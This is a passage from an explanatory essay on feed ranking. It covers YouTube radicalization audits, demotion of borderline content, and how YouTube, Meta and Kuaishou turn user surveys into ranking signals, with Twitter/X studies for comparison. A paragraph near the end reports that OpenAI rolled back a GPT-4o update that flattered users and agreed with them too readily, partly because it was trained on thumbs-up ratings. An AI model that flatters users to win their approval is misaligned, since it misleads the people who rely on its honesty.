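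On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had watched. The difference was small for people with centrist tastes, and it grew by roughly one standard deviation of the partisanship scores for every 30 far-right videos among the first 60. In a second experiment, bots switched from a far-right history to a moderate one. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

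This is good evidence that YouTube's system did not push passive viewers towards more extreme videos. It doesn't show what people would have watched without recommendations, because the real histories include videos that people found through them. The bots also didn't pick the most extreme of the 30 videos in the sidebar, as a person with far-right tastes would.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to log the videos that 1,181 Americans watched, and the recommendations shown beside them, between July and December 2020. Only 6% watched anything from a channel that experts had listed as extremist, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on those channels. About 85% of the views came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel,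 and roughly half came from links outside YouTube.

Chen and colleagues also counted "rabbit hole" events, in which someone follows a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel without subscribing to any channel of that kind. These events made up 0.01% of video visits and happened to 3% of participants, or 1% when counting only moves to extremist channels. One percent of the 250 million US users that Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite would be 2.5 million people, but this estimate is based on very few participants and covers only desktop browsing.

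*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* reports less reassuring results. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts on political videos from very left to very right, then had each follow 20 "up next" recommendations in a row. The share of recommendations that led to channels on their list of problematic ones rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the accounts encountered at least one such channel. These figures are consistent, since a 2.2% chance at each of 20 independent steps would also produce 36%. But the list includes categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", so many of these channels may never have posted anything that YouTube would class as borderline. The accounts also followed every recommendation, while Chen and colleagues found that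 people watching ordinary videos almost never followed one to an alternative or extremist channel.

### What YouTube recommended before 2019

None of these three audits can rule out harm from YouTube's earlier system. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period after 2019, because testing the earlier system would mean recreating it. Chen and colleagues point out that people who subscribed to extremist channels by 2020 may have discovered them through recommendations years before, in which case the data would record a lasting effect of the old ranking as the viewer's own choice. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* makes the same point about its own evidence on first exposure.

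The most direct evidence on the change comes from Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer. Thompson reports that they collected YouTube's recommendations every day for 15 months. At the peak in 2018, nearly one in ten recommendations led to a conspiracy video. That share began to fall in early 2019 and was 40% below its peak a year later. Ten channels that had received a fifth of the conspiracy recommendations almost disappeared from them. *Can YouTube Quiet Its Conspiracy Theorists?* (Nicas, 2020) also describes a large but uneven improvement.

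YouTube objected that the collection did not reflect how its recommendations work or how people watch. That is a good reason not to treat one in ten as a typical viewer's experience, but a weaker reason to doubt the downward trend, which began just as the demotions did. If watch time from these recommendations fell by 70%, as YouTube reported, it had previously been more than three times as high. That is evidence that YouTube's ranking used to give such videos much more exposure, but it does not show how many people changed their beliefs.

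### Why someone has to decide what counts

Penalizing borderline content requires a platform to judge individual videos, which YouTube did not have to do when it replaced views with watch time. The penalty uses a quality score that is the same for every viewer, and someone has to define quality. This lets the platform act on a false video even if its viewers are satisfied with it, a problem that survey-based ranking does not solve.

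Requiring raters to agree limits the power of any one rater, but it also means fewer videos are demoted. Woojin Kim, a YouTube vice president, told Thompson that videos on contentious political topics are often marked as not borderline because raters are divided, and the classifier learns to treat similar videos the same way. This protects legitimate argument, but it also makes a false claim less likely to be demoted as more people believe it.

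FIRE, a US free-speech group, has a broader objection. It argues that platforms should moderate political speech under narrow, well-defined rules that they can enforce consistently. Penalizing content that comes close to breaking those rules necessarily goes beyond them. Demotions are also hard to contest. Mark Sargent, a flat-earth campaigner, did not work out that YouTube had demoted his videos until new viewers stopped arriving in January 2019. Publishing the full criteria would help creators like him understand why they were demoted, but YouTube's engineers worry that it would also help people evade demotion.

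*To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* argues that platforms can't police speech at their scale without making an unacceptable number of errors. It favors design changes, such as no longer rewarding comments and shares. These changes avoid judging individual posts, but they can still need a classifier. Facebook needed one when it applied its changes only to political posts.

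### Changes at Meta and YouTube since 2025

According to Hendrix (2025), Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that Meta would replace its US fact-checkers with notes written by users, remove some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender, and change how it enforces its policies. Daring Fireball (2025) quotes an accompanying post in which Kaplan wrote that Meta had been "over-enforcing our rules" and limiting legitimate political debate. The site complained that admitting mistakes without naming them was only "a change in vibes".

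If Zuckerberg was right in 2018 that allowed posts get the most engagement when they come close to breaking the rules, wherever those rules are set, then some of the posts that Meta removed before it relaxed its rules should now be among the most engaging it allows. Whether they also spread the furthest depends on which demotions remain.

YouTube's policy page still describes the demotion of borderline content and cites the 2019 result. Meta has also kept demotions, but its policy, as updated in July 2025, treats borderline content differently from what Zuckerberg proposed. Under that policy, Facebook reduces many kinds of low-quality content for everyone, but it uses personalized ranking to make borderline content less visible "for those who prefer not to see it".

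This spares people who dislike such posts without limiting what others see, and it relies less on Meta's own judgement of the content. But it may not change what creators post very much. In the earlier example, if Facebook hid the edge version from 40% of users and showed it as usual to the rest, that version would still get 900 views, compared with 500 for the mild one. Facebook also has to know who prefers not to see these posts. If it uses engagement to find out, it will misread the people Zuckerberg described, who react to a post and say afterwards that they didn't like it.

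## Turning survey answers into a ranking signal

In engagement data, someone who reacts to a post and later wishes they hadn't seen it looks the same as someone who enjoyed it. To tell them apart, a platform has to ask users, and YouTube, Facebook and Kuaishou all do this with item-level surveys, which ask about one specific post or video. But a feed needs a score for every item it might show each user, and hardly anyone answers surveys. The platform therefore has to correct for differences between people who answer and people who don't, predict what everyone else would have answered, and decide how much weight to give that prediction relative to clicks and watch time.

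### Star ratings and valued watch time

YouTube asks viewers to rate videos they have watched from one to five stars. It counts the time they spent on a video as "valued watch time" only if they give it four or five stars. YouTube also asks people why they gave a video one or two stars, or why they gave it four or five, for instance because it was inspirational or meaningful.

To calculate valued watch time correctly, YouTube has to match each rating to the number of minutes watched by the viewer who gave it. Suppose half of a video's viewers watch for six minutes and rate it highly, while the other half watch for two minutes and rate it poorly. Multiplying the average viewing time of four minutes by the half of ratings that are high gives two minutes of valued watch time per viewer. The true figure is three minutes, because the satisfied viewers watched for longer.

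This measure doesn't count minutes that people rate poorly, but it still favors long videos, as total watch time does. A 40-second video that everyone gives five stars scores lower than a ten-minute video that only one viewer in ten watches to the end and rates highly.

### Correcting for who answers

Most people ignore satisfaction surveys. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which only about 2% of surveys got a response. The Google researchers don't name the platform, but its survey matches YouTube's, which uses a scale of one to five and counts four and five as satisfied. The platform shows surveys to all users at the same rate and asks each about a video sampled from their recent history. Only about one in several thousand recorded actions has a rating.

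Even when a survey goes to a random sample of users, the people who answer may not be representative, which causes an error called nonresponse bias. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Traverse, Potter and colleagues, 2020) found that response rates and ratings rose together in a large survey dataset, because people are more likely to answer when they are satisfied.

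Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for differences in how likely people are to answer a survey. A person's propensity is the chance that they will answer if asked, and each answer counts as 1 divided by that chance.

| Viewers (invented figures) | Asked | Answers | High ratings | Weight per answer | Weighted answers | Weighted high ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 360 | 25 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
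| First-time viewers | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 50 | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Without weights, 82% of the answers (410 of 500) are high ratings. With weights, the figure is 70% (14,000 of 20,000). The unweighted figure is too high because subscribers made up half of the people asked but gave four-fifths of the answers.

The correction works only if, within each group, people who answer are as satisfied on average as people who don't. Suppose satisfied first-time viewers answer twice as often as dissatisfied ones. The group's 50 high ratings then represent half as many people as its 50 low ratings, so only a third of first-time viewers are satisfied and the true overall figure is about 62%. Weighting by group can't detect this, because the platform doesn't know how the people who didn't answer felt. Very large weights are also risky. If someone has a 0.1% chance of answering, their answer counts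 a thousand times, and so does any mistake they make in giving it.

Traverse and colleagues had no fixed groups like these. They trained one neural network to make two predictions for each user and video, the chance that the user would answer a survey and the rating they would give. The two predictions share the lower layers of the network. When the network learns to predict ratings, it minimizes a weighted sum of its errors:

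L = Σ (1 / p̂ᵢ) · error(ŝᵢ, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the rating in answer i, ŝᵢ is the predicted rating, and p̂ᵢ is the predicted chance that this person would answer.

Weights help even when a network can distinguish subscribers from first-time viewers and learn a separate satisfaction rate for each. The network has a limited number of answers and parameters, so it has to trade errors on one group against errors on the other. Without weights, training would mostly reduce errors on subscribers. Weighting made the predictions more accurate for people and videos with low response rates without making them worse elsewhere. Traverse and colleagues also reported that ranking with the corrected predictions raised user satisfaction in live A/B tests.

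### Predicting the missing answers

Watching behavior alone is a poor substitute for the missing ratings. Christakopoulou and colleagues compared more than two million ratings with the share of each video that the viewer had watched. People who watched more of a video tended to rate it higher, but people who watched the same share often gave very different ratings.

Their model instead predicts the chance of a four- or five-star rating from several kinds of information. Watch time alone was a less useful predictor than the identity of the video. The user's history and circumstances, such as the time of day and type of device, predicted ratings as well as all the information about the video combined. A model with no information about the video can learn only that some people, at some times, are happier with what they watch or more generous with stars. That helps it predict ratings, but not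 choose between two videos for the same person. The model performed best with both kinds of information.

Most of the ratings were high, so a model could be right most of the time by predicting that everyone was satisfied. To prevent this, Christakopoulou and colleagues gave extra weight to ratings of one to three stars and found that counting each one three or five times worked best. The extra weight makes dissatisfaction look more common than it is. If 20% of ratings are low and each counts three times, they make up 43% of the training data by weight. The researchers therefore adjusted the predicted probabilities to match the real mix of ratings.

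YouTube checks its predictions by holding back some survey answers from training. If the model predicts a 70% chance of a high rating for each of 1,000 held-back answers, about 700 of them should be high ratings. This check can show whether the model has memorized its training data or become out of date, but not how well it predicts for people who never answer surveys, because every held-back answer came from someone who did.

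Facebook had a similar shortage of data from "Show More" and "Show Less", buttons that let users say what they want in their feeds. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) explains that someone might use these buttons once a month but like or comment on posts every day. Meta therefore trained its model first on plentiful data, such as likes and shares, and then adjusted it using the rarer button presses. This lets the model learn what posts have in common before it learns which ones people want more of.

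Meta also had to decide how to treat posts where people pressed neither button. It left them out and trained the model only on posts where people had pressed one, with "Show More" as a positive example and "Show Less" as a negative one. Models that predict likes normally treat the absence of a like as a negative example. If Meta had done the same here, and people pressed "Show More" on one post in 10,000, the model would have predicted a chance of about 0.01% for nearly everything, too small to affect the ranking. Trained only on button presses, the model instead predicts which button someone would press if they had to choose. The disadvantage is that many people may have no strong feelings about a post, but the model still predicts a preference for them.

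### Combining satisfaction with engagement

A platform can now estimate that another viewer has, say, an 85% chance of rating the bread video highly. To use this estimate, the platform has to combine it with its predictions of clicks and viewing time.

*Recommending what video to watch next* (2019) describes a system with several competing objectives. Elfrink (2019) explains in *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* that these are divided into engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. The satisfaction group includes actions that many users never take, which is one reason Christakopoulou and colleagues preferred surveys.

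Using one fully shared network to predict every objective can make the predictions worse, because a feature that makes a click likely may make a good rating unlikely. Separate networks avoid that conflict, but the one for the rarer signal has much less data to learn from. The 2019 system used a compromise called a multi-gate mixture of experts, in which all objectives share a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a separate gate for each objective sets how much each expert contributes. The system also corrected for selection bias in user feedback, such as the tendency to click whatever is at the top, as people do with search results. The researchers reported substantial improvements in recommendation quality on one of the world's largest video platforms.

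A value model can add the satisfaction prediction to predicted watch time or multiply the two. In the earlier example with four videos, people who clicked on the padded video watched for 6 minutes, and 35% rated it highly. People who clicked on the tutorial watched for 3.5 minutes, and 85% rated it highly. Both videos had the same chance of a click. If the platform adds a bonus of w minutes times the chance of a high rating, the padded video scores 6 + 0.35w and the tutorial scores 3.5 + 0.85w, so the tutorial wins only if w is more than 5. If the platform multiplies instead, as in the earlier table, the tutorial wins without a bonus to tune. Multiplying also prevents a long video that nobody likes from winning on length alone.

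YouTube has also tried to learn how to combine predictions into a ranking. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) notes that most earlier systems tuned the settings of a formula that engineers had designed. The new system, which YouTube has deployed, uses predictions of short-term behavior to choose a whole list of videos, aiming to maximize long-term satisfaction. It includes a method for keeping the trade-offs between objectives stable. A learned combination may have no single weight that shows how many minutes of watch time a good rating is worth.

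Platforms can also use surveys mainly to avoid bad experiences. *USM* (2024) points out that recommendation systems give more weight to positive feedback because negative feedback is scarce. Its method surveys people in the feed, predicts their answers and uses the predictions to limit negative experiences. X subtracts points for predicted blocks and reports for a similar purpose, but a survey can also reach people who dislike a post and scroll past it.

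### Satisfaction as a reward

Christakopoulou and colleagues changed the reward in a recommendation system trained by reinforcement learning, multiplying engagement by the predicted chance of a high rating. The existing version based the reward on engagement alone. Such a system learns to make recommendations that lead to larger rewards. The reward for each recommendation depends on what the user does afterward, including what they do with later recommendations, which counts at a discount.

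Multiplying the reward by the predicted chance of a high rating reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. It worked better to multiply only when that chance was above 0.75 and to set the reward to zero otherwise.

In the earlier example, simple multiplication ranked the cliffhanger clip above the tutorial. Only 60% of the clip's viewers rated it highly, so a threshold of 0.75 cuts its score to zero and the tutorial ranks higher. But a more skillful cliffhanger that 80% of viewers enjoyed at the time would pass, even if few of them were glad the next day that they had watched it.

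The researchers tested the new reward for more than a month on a fixed set of randomly assigned users. Five-star ratings rose by 0.48%, and ratings of one or two stars fell by 1.89%. Because ratings were rare, the researchers relied mainly on a measure that combined engagement with ratings predicted by a separate model. By that measure, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%.

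A measure based on predicted ratings could share the mistakes of the model it is supposed to test, even though the two models had different designs and mostly different inputs. Likes, dislikes and dismissals provide a better check because the researchers had not used them to train the satisfaction model. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals fell by 3.03%. These effects are small, but the new reward changed only one of several systems that suggested candidate videos, and a separate ranking model still determined which of those videos people saw.

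### Meta's True Interest survey

Meta introduced a survey-based model for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, in January 2026. Every day, it randomly selects some viewing sessions and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5 about a video they have just watched. According to Meta, a good match involves more than the topic, since people also care about a video's sound, production style and mood. (Meta has separately tested a question about whether people intend to return, covered under return visits.)

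Meta receives thousands of survey answers a day, which is very few for a platform of its size. It weights them to correct for sampling and nonresponse, then reduces the five-point scale to two categories. This loses the difference between a 4 and a 5 but removes some of the noise from people using the scale differently.

Meta uses these answers to train a small model called User True Interest Survey (UTIS). UTIS takes the main ranking model's predictions of likes, shares, viewing time and other actions, plus some new features about the user and the video, and estimates the chance that the video matches the user's interests. It might learn, for example, that a long predicted viewing time is a stronger sign of interest when a like is also probable.

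This design lets a small model learn from very little data, because the main model already provides most of the description of users and videos. But the small model gives the same score to any two videos with the same predictions and features, even if viewers would rate one much lower.

Meta compared UTIS with the rules it had previously used to guess people's interests. With UTIS, precision, the share of predicted good matches that viewers agreed with, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of all good matches that the method identified, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%.

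These figures are consistent with each other only if about 39% of the videos compared were good matches. The results for every 1,000 videos would then be roughly as follows.

| Per 1,000 videos (calculated from Meta's figures) | Earlier rules | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Good matches identified | 178 | 260 |
| Good matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Other videos wrongly identified as good matches | 191 | 151 |

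Calling every video a poor match would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules. UTIS is clearly better, but the rules were a weak baseline, and UTIS still misses a third of the good matches.

UTIS affects the feed at two stages. In the final ranking, its estimate is another input to the value model, so a high score gives a video a "modest boost" and a low score demotes it. Earlier, when Facebook selects candidate videos, Meta uses UTIS to revise its profile of each user's interests and trains some of the candidate-selection models to imitate UTIS's scores. This earlier stage matters because the value model can't promote a niche video that wasn't selected as a candidate.

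Meta then ran A/B tests with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. If the changes in ratings are relative and about 39% of ratings were high beforehand, the share of high ratings rose to about 41%. Meta also reports that every use of UTIS it deployed improved retention.

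The increase in high ratings shows that the model improved answers to the question it was trained on, but people might not have given better answers to a different question, such as whether the video was worth their time. The rise in engagement is evidence that matching interests didn't make the feed less attractive, though it can't confirm that the feed became more valuable.

### Kuaishou's questionnaire

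Kuaishou asks a more direct question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", in a small panel below the video. The user can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" without interrupting the video. Li, He and colleagues describe the system in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026). They argue that questions about interests reveal lasting tastes, while this question captures the immediate experience.

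The panel appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that people have seen enough to form an opinion. Someone who leaves a misleading video after three seconds never sees it, although their short viewing time already indicates that something was wrong. A more serious problem is that people can answer before the end. Someone halfway through a cliffhanger may tap "Satisfied" without knowing that the video withholds the ending.

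Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of video views, and users respond less than 2% of the time, which gives fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. A platform with a billion views a day would get fewer than 100,000 answers a day, while it would record clicks and viewing times for every view.

Li and colleagues checked survey answers against people's behavior. People who tapped "Satisfied" were more likely than usual to show signs of enjoyment, such as liking the video, and people who tapped "Dissatisfied" were less likely to. This suggests that the taps weren't random. But survey answers are most useful when they disagree with behavior, and a general correlation doesn't show whether the answer or the behavior is right when they do.

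#### Keeping rare answers from being swamped

Kuaishou has thousands of viewing records for every survey answer, so if it trained one network on both, the answers would have almost no influence. Training slightly changes a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch of data, and the viewing records would cause most of that change.

Li and colleagues therefore created a separate set of parameters for survey answers. In the lower layers, the main network multiplies its input x by a large matrix of parameters, W₀. The researchers add a small correction using a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation:

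main output = W₀x

correction = BAx

A and B are thin matrices with far fewer parameters than W₀. If W₀ is 512 × 512, it has 262,144 parameters. If A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, they have 8,192 in total, about 3% as many, so training them takes much less data.

Above these layers, the network splits into two branches, one predicting behavior and the other predicting survey answers. Both branches receive the sum of the main output and the correction. Of these weights, viewing data updates only W₀, and survey answers update only A and B. The behavior branch therefore benefits from what the network learns from surveys, and the much larger volume of viewing data can't overwrite that learning.

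#### The preference loss

The separate parameters protect the survey answers, but the answers affect the ranking only indirectly because Kuaishou ranks videos by the behavior branch's score. Li and colleagues strengthened this effect by adapting direct preference optimization, a method developed for training language models on comparisons made by people.

It uses pairs of videos, one with a better survey answer than the other. Let y⁺ and y⁻ be the behavior branch's scores for the preferred and less preferred video, and let s⁺ and s⁻ be the survey branch's scores. The loss, which training tries to reduce, can be written as:

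loss = −log σ( 0.1 × [ log(y⁺ / y⁻) − log(s⁺ / s⁻) ] )

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the behavior branch favors the preferred video more strongly, compared with how strongly the survey branch favors it.

Suppose the behavior branch gives the two videos scores of 0.6 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.2, and the survey branch gives them 0.8 and 0.4, a ratio of 2. The loss is 0.719. If training raises the behavior branch's ratio to 2, the loss falls to 0.693, and if the ratio reaches 3, it falls to 0.673. The loss keeps falling even after the behavior branch's ratio exceeds the survey branch's, so something else has to limit the ratio.

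The total loss is a weighted sum of the preference loss, the errors in predicting behavior and the errors in predicting survey answers. Giving the preference loss more weight improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse, probably because the network learned less from the behavioral data.

Ordinary preference optimization takes its reference scores from a fixed model. Kuaishou takes them from the survey branch, which it keeps updating as new answers arrive, so the reference changes with people's tastes. Any effect the surveys have on ranking comes through the behavior branch's score, whereas Meta adds a separate survey term to its ranking formula.

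#### Offline and live results

Li and colleagues first compared their method with others using past questionnaire answers from two parts of the app. Their method put a video that the user had called satisfying at the top of the list 47.7% of the time in one part and 51.1% in the other. The best competing method, SAQRec, did so 46.9% and 48.1% of the time, and a version of Christakopoulou and colleagues' method did so 44.6% and 44.9% of the time. Li and colleagues rebuilt the competing methods within their own system, so these versions may not have been as well tuned as the originals. Removing the LoRA correction reduced performance more than removing any other component.

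They then ran a live test for seven days on 5.1% of the main traffic. The comparison group used Kuaishou's existing ranking model.

| Change in live test | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Likes | +0.497% | +0.243% |
| Comments | +0.179% | +0.978% |
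| Forwarded videos | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The results are similar in both scenarios, so they are less likely to be due to chance or to something peculiar to one part of the app. Li and colleagues interpret the extra time in the app as a sign of "sustained user value", but a seven-day test can't establish that, since more effective exploits would also add time. The fall in dissatisfied answers is evidence against exploits as the explanation, at least for exploits people notice while watching.

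Meta and Kuaishou both reported on their own systems, and outsiders have no access to the survey answers or the test data. Companies are also more likely to launch and publicize a change that raises both ratings and use. The two results therefore show that survey-based ranking can increase satisfaction and engagement together, but they do not show how often a platform would have to choose between them.

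## What survey-based ranking fixes and what it misses

The best independent test of survey-based ranking is a study of Twitter. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the tweets Twitter showed people with the tweets those people said they wanted, then re-ranked the tweets by those people's answers.

### An independent test on Twitter

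In February 2023, 806 regular Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline while hiding them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no" to whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. Many took part more than once, completing 1,730 surveys in total.

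People wanted 65% of the engagement-ranked tweets and 63% of the chronological ones, and rated the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher on average. This gain is tiny, although engagement ranking had a large effect on use in Twitter's own long-running test. For political tweets, engagement ranking did worse than chronological order. People did not want 22% of the political tweets it chose, compared with 16% of those in the chronological timeline, and rated its choices 0.18 standard deviations lower on average.

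The political tweets that Twitter's ranking chose were also angrier. Readers judged that 62% of them expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timeline, and that 44% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 37%.

Milli and colleagues then built a new timeline for each person from the roughly 20 tweets that person had rated. They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. A second version took half a point off any tweet that expressed hostility towards the other side. The table shows how each timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

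| Outcome | Twitter's engagement ranking | Ranking by answers | Ranking by answers, with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Readers' opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

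Ranking tweets by survey answers removed most, but not all, of the anger and hostility that engagement ranking had added. About half of the tweets available to rank came from engagement ranking, and people said they wanted some of the angry ones.

This is close to a best case, because the new timelines used people's actual answers about every tweet, which no platform has. The re-ranking was also an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not registered in advance. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and about three-quarters of them leaned left. This kind of test also can't show what people would post if a platform ranked by survey answers for years.

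### The cost in exposure to opposing views

The new timelines were less partisan and less hostile almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents barely changed, making up 34% of political tweets under engagement ranking and 33% under ranking by survey answers. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer insults aimed at Democrats but about as many aimed at Republicans.

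Engagement ranking accounted for some of the opposing tweets. Among the political tweets shown to left-leaning users, it had doubled the share that leaned right, from 8% to 16%. Ranking by survey answers more than reversed this increase, leaving people with a smaller share of opposing tweets than the chronological timeline did.

This drawback may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. One explanation is that people favor their own race or religion partly by reflex, but favor their own political side even after thinking about it.

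The hostility penalty avoided most of the drawback. It halved the share of political tweets that attacked the reader's opponents, to 17%, without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. It also showed people just as many tweets they wanted, because a hostile tweet marked "yes" still scored 0.5, more than any tweet marked "indifferent". Because people wanted nearly two-thirds of the tweets, many had more than ten they wanted, and the penalty determined which of those they saw. A finer rating scale would produce fewer ties, so a penalty this small would have less effect.

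A platform would also need a classifier to recognize hostility in tweets that nobody had rated, and would face the same disputes over it as over borderline content. But it could choose from thousands of tweets instead of 20, and might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

### The same gap on X in 2024

More recent evidence suggests that the gap between what people value and what the feed promotes persisted after Twitter became X in July 2023. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 US users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the basic values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values users said they held. The posts available from accounts people followed matched their values fairly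 well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation was −0.15 for the values the feed amplified.

Replies may be part of the reason. The posts people liked and reposted tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to matched only slightly for Republicans and not at all for Democrats. The weights Twitter published in 2023 heavily favored replies over likes. If replies cause much of the gap, X could narrow it by reducing the weight on replies, without running any surveys. But Epstein and colleagues recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they did not test the explanation experimentally.

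### Facebook's internal tests

Two tests at Facebook, which Cunningham and colleagues describe from internal company documents, suggest that predicted survey answers can deliver some of the same benefits in a live feed. In one of them, in 2020, Facebook used predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time" to help rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days.

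In 2022, Facebook tested a model that predicted whether someone would dislike a post, using signals such as clicks on the X in its top corner. The "worth your time" measure rose 3.3%, and a measure of whether posts helped people understand political issues rose 3.9%. Viral inflammatory content became 8% to 10% less common.

The second test is more persuasive in one respect, because the dislike model learned from people's objections to posts but improved answers to several different survey questions. Meta's Reels model improved answers to the same question it had learned to predict. Both tests still relied on Facebook's own definitions of misinformation and inflammatory content, and 15 days is too short for publishers to adapt.

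It is unclear how many platforms rank this way. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were using item-level surveys, but platforms that send staff to such a workshop may be unusually interested in surveys. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys as recommendation signals "far from pervasive".

### Wording and crowded scales

Small changes in wording can change what a survey measures. Several people at the workshop had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Asking about other people can draw out feelings that respondents won't admit to, but it replaces a report of their own experience with a guess about someone else's. Answers also differed between "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Someone who enjoys a cruel joke about a politician,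 for example, might say yes to the first question and no to the second.

Another problem with five-point scales is that most answers are a 4 or a 5. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and it doesn't distinguish well between posts that were somewhat worth someone's time and posts that were very much worth it. YouTube has tried a scale with more positive options: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

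Suppose 90% of viewers give four or five stars to a compilation of cat clips, and 88% give them to a lecture on managing debt (these figures are invented). A platform that counts high ratings will rank the cat clips slightly higher. On a scale stretched to include "absolutely outstanding", perhaps 5% of viewers would choose that answer for the cat clips and 30% for the lecture. Counting only the top answer would reveal that difference, but it would also favor videos that a few people adore and everyone else dislikes.

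### Ranking by predictions instead of answers

Few people answer surveys, so feeds rely mostly on predicted answers, which can be poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, though it could do better in some cases. At 0.2, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. No model could reach a perfect correlation of 1, because the same person might give a video three stars one day and four the next. Even a weak prediction can help when there are thousands of candidates to choose from, but many of the feed's choices can still be wrong. Several platforms also found that one model could work better for some subjects or users than for others, for instance for posts about cats than about politics.

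Some of the errors are systematic, because survey models rely partly on engagement data. Meta's Reels model includes predicted likes and viewing time among its inputs. When people have never pressed "Show More" or "Show Less", Meta uses their other interactions on Facebook to infer what they would want.

Content can get a high predicted satisfaction score without satisfying people if it produces the kind of engagement that usually accompanies high ratings. Suppose that in a platform's past data, 80% of viewers who finished and liked a video also rated it highly. A creator then starts withholding the ending of each video and asking viewers to like it if they want part two. Viewers finish and like these videos, so a model that predicts ratings from engagement predicts that about 80% of them would rate the videos highly, although the true figure might be 40%.

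Survey answers should eventually correct the model, but slowly. At Kuaishou's rate of less than one answer per 10,000 views, a video would collect fewer than five answers in its first 50,000 views. Testing the model on answers held back from training might not reveal its errors on a new kind of video, because very few of those answers would be about such videos.

### When people are satisfied by something false

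More accurate predictions would not solve the problem of false content that people like. Someone with back pain may give five stars to a confident video about a phony cure and discover only months later that the cure doesn't work. YouTube asks viewers the reasons for their ratings, but this may not help, because such a video can seem inspirational and meaningful. Goodrow says that borderline videos satisfy only a very small portion of viewers, which means they do satisfy some. YouTube uses a separate classifier to demote them.

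Facebook's 2020 test gives a rough idea of how much surveys can reduce misinformation. Adding predicted survey answers to the ranking formula cut views of misinformation by 12%. Some of the remaining views were probably due to the engagement predictions still in the formula, so giving the survey more weight might have reduced them further.

ChatGPT had a similar problem in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI identified several causes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. A thumbs-up is a deliberate expression of approval, closer to a survey answer than to a click, and most people who gave one were probably sincere. Training the model to earn more approval still encouraged flattery, because people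 often approve of being flattered.

### Who chooses the question

A company can influence what users appear to want by choosing what to ask them. Multiple platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers agreed with their existing quality measures. There is a reasonable case for this, because a company has a better justification for demoting posts if users independently call them low quality too.

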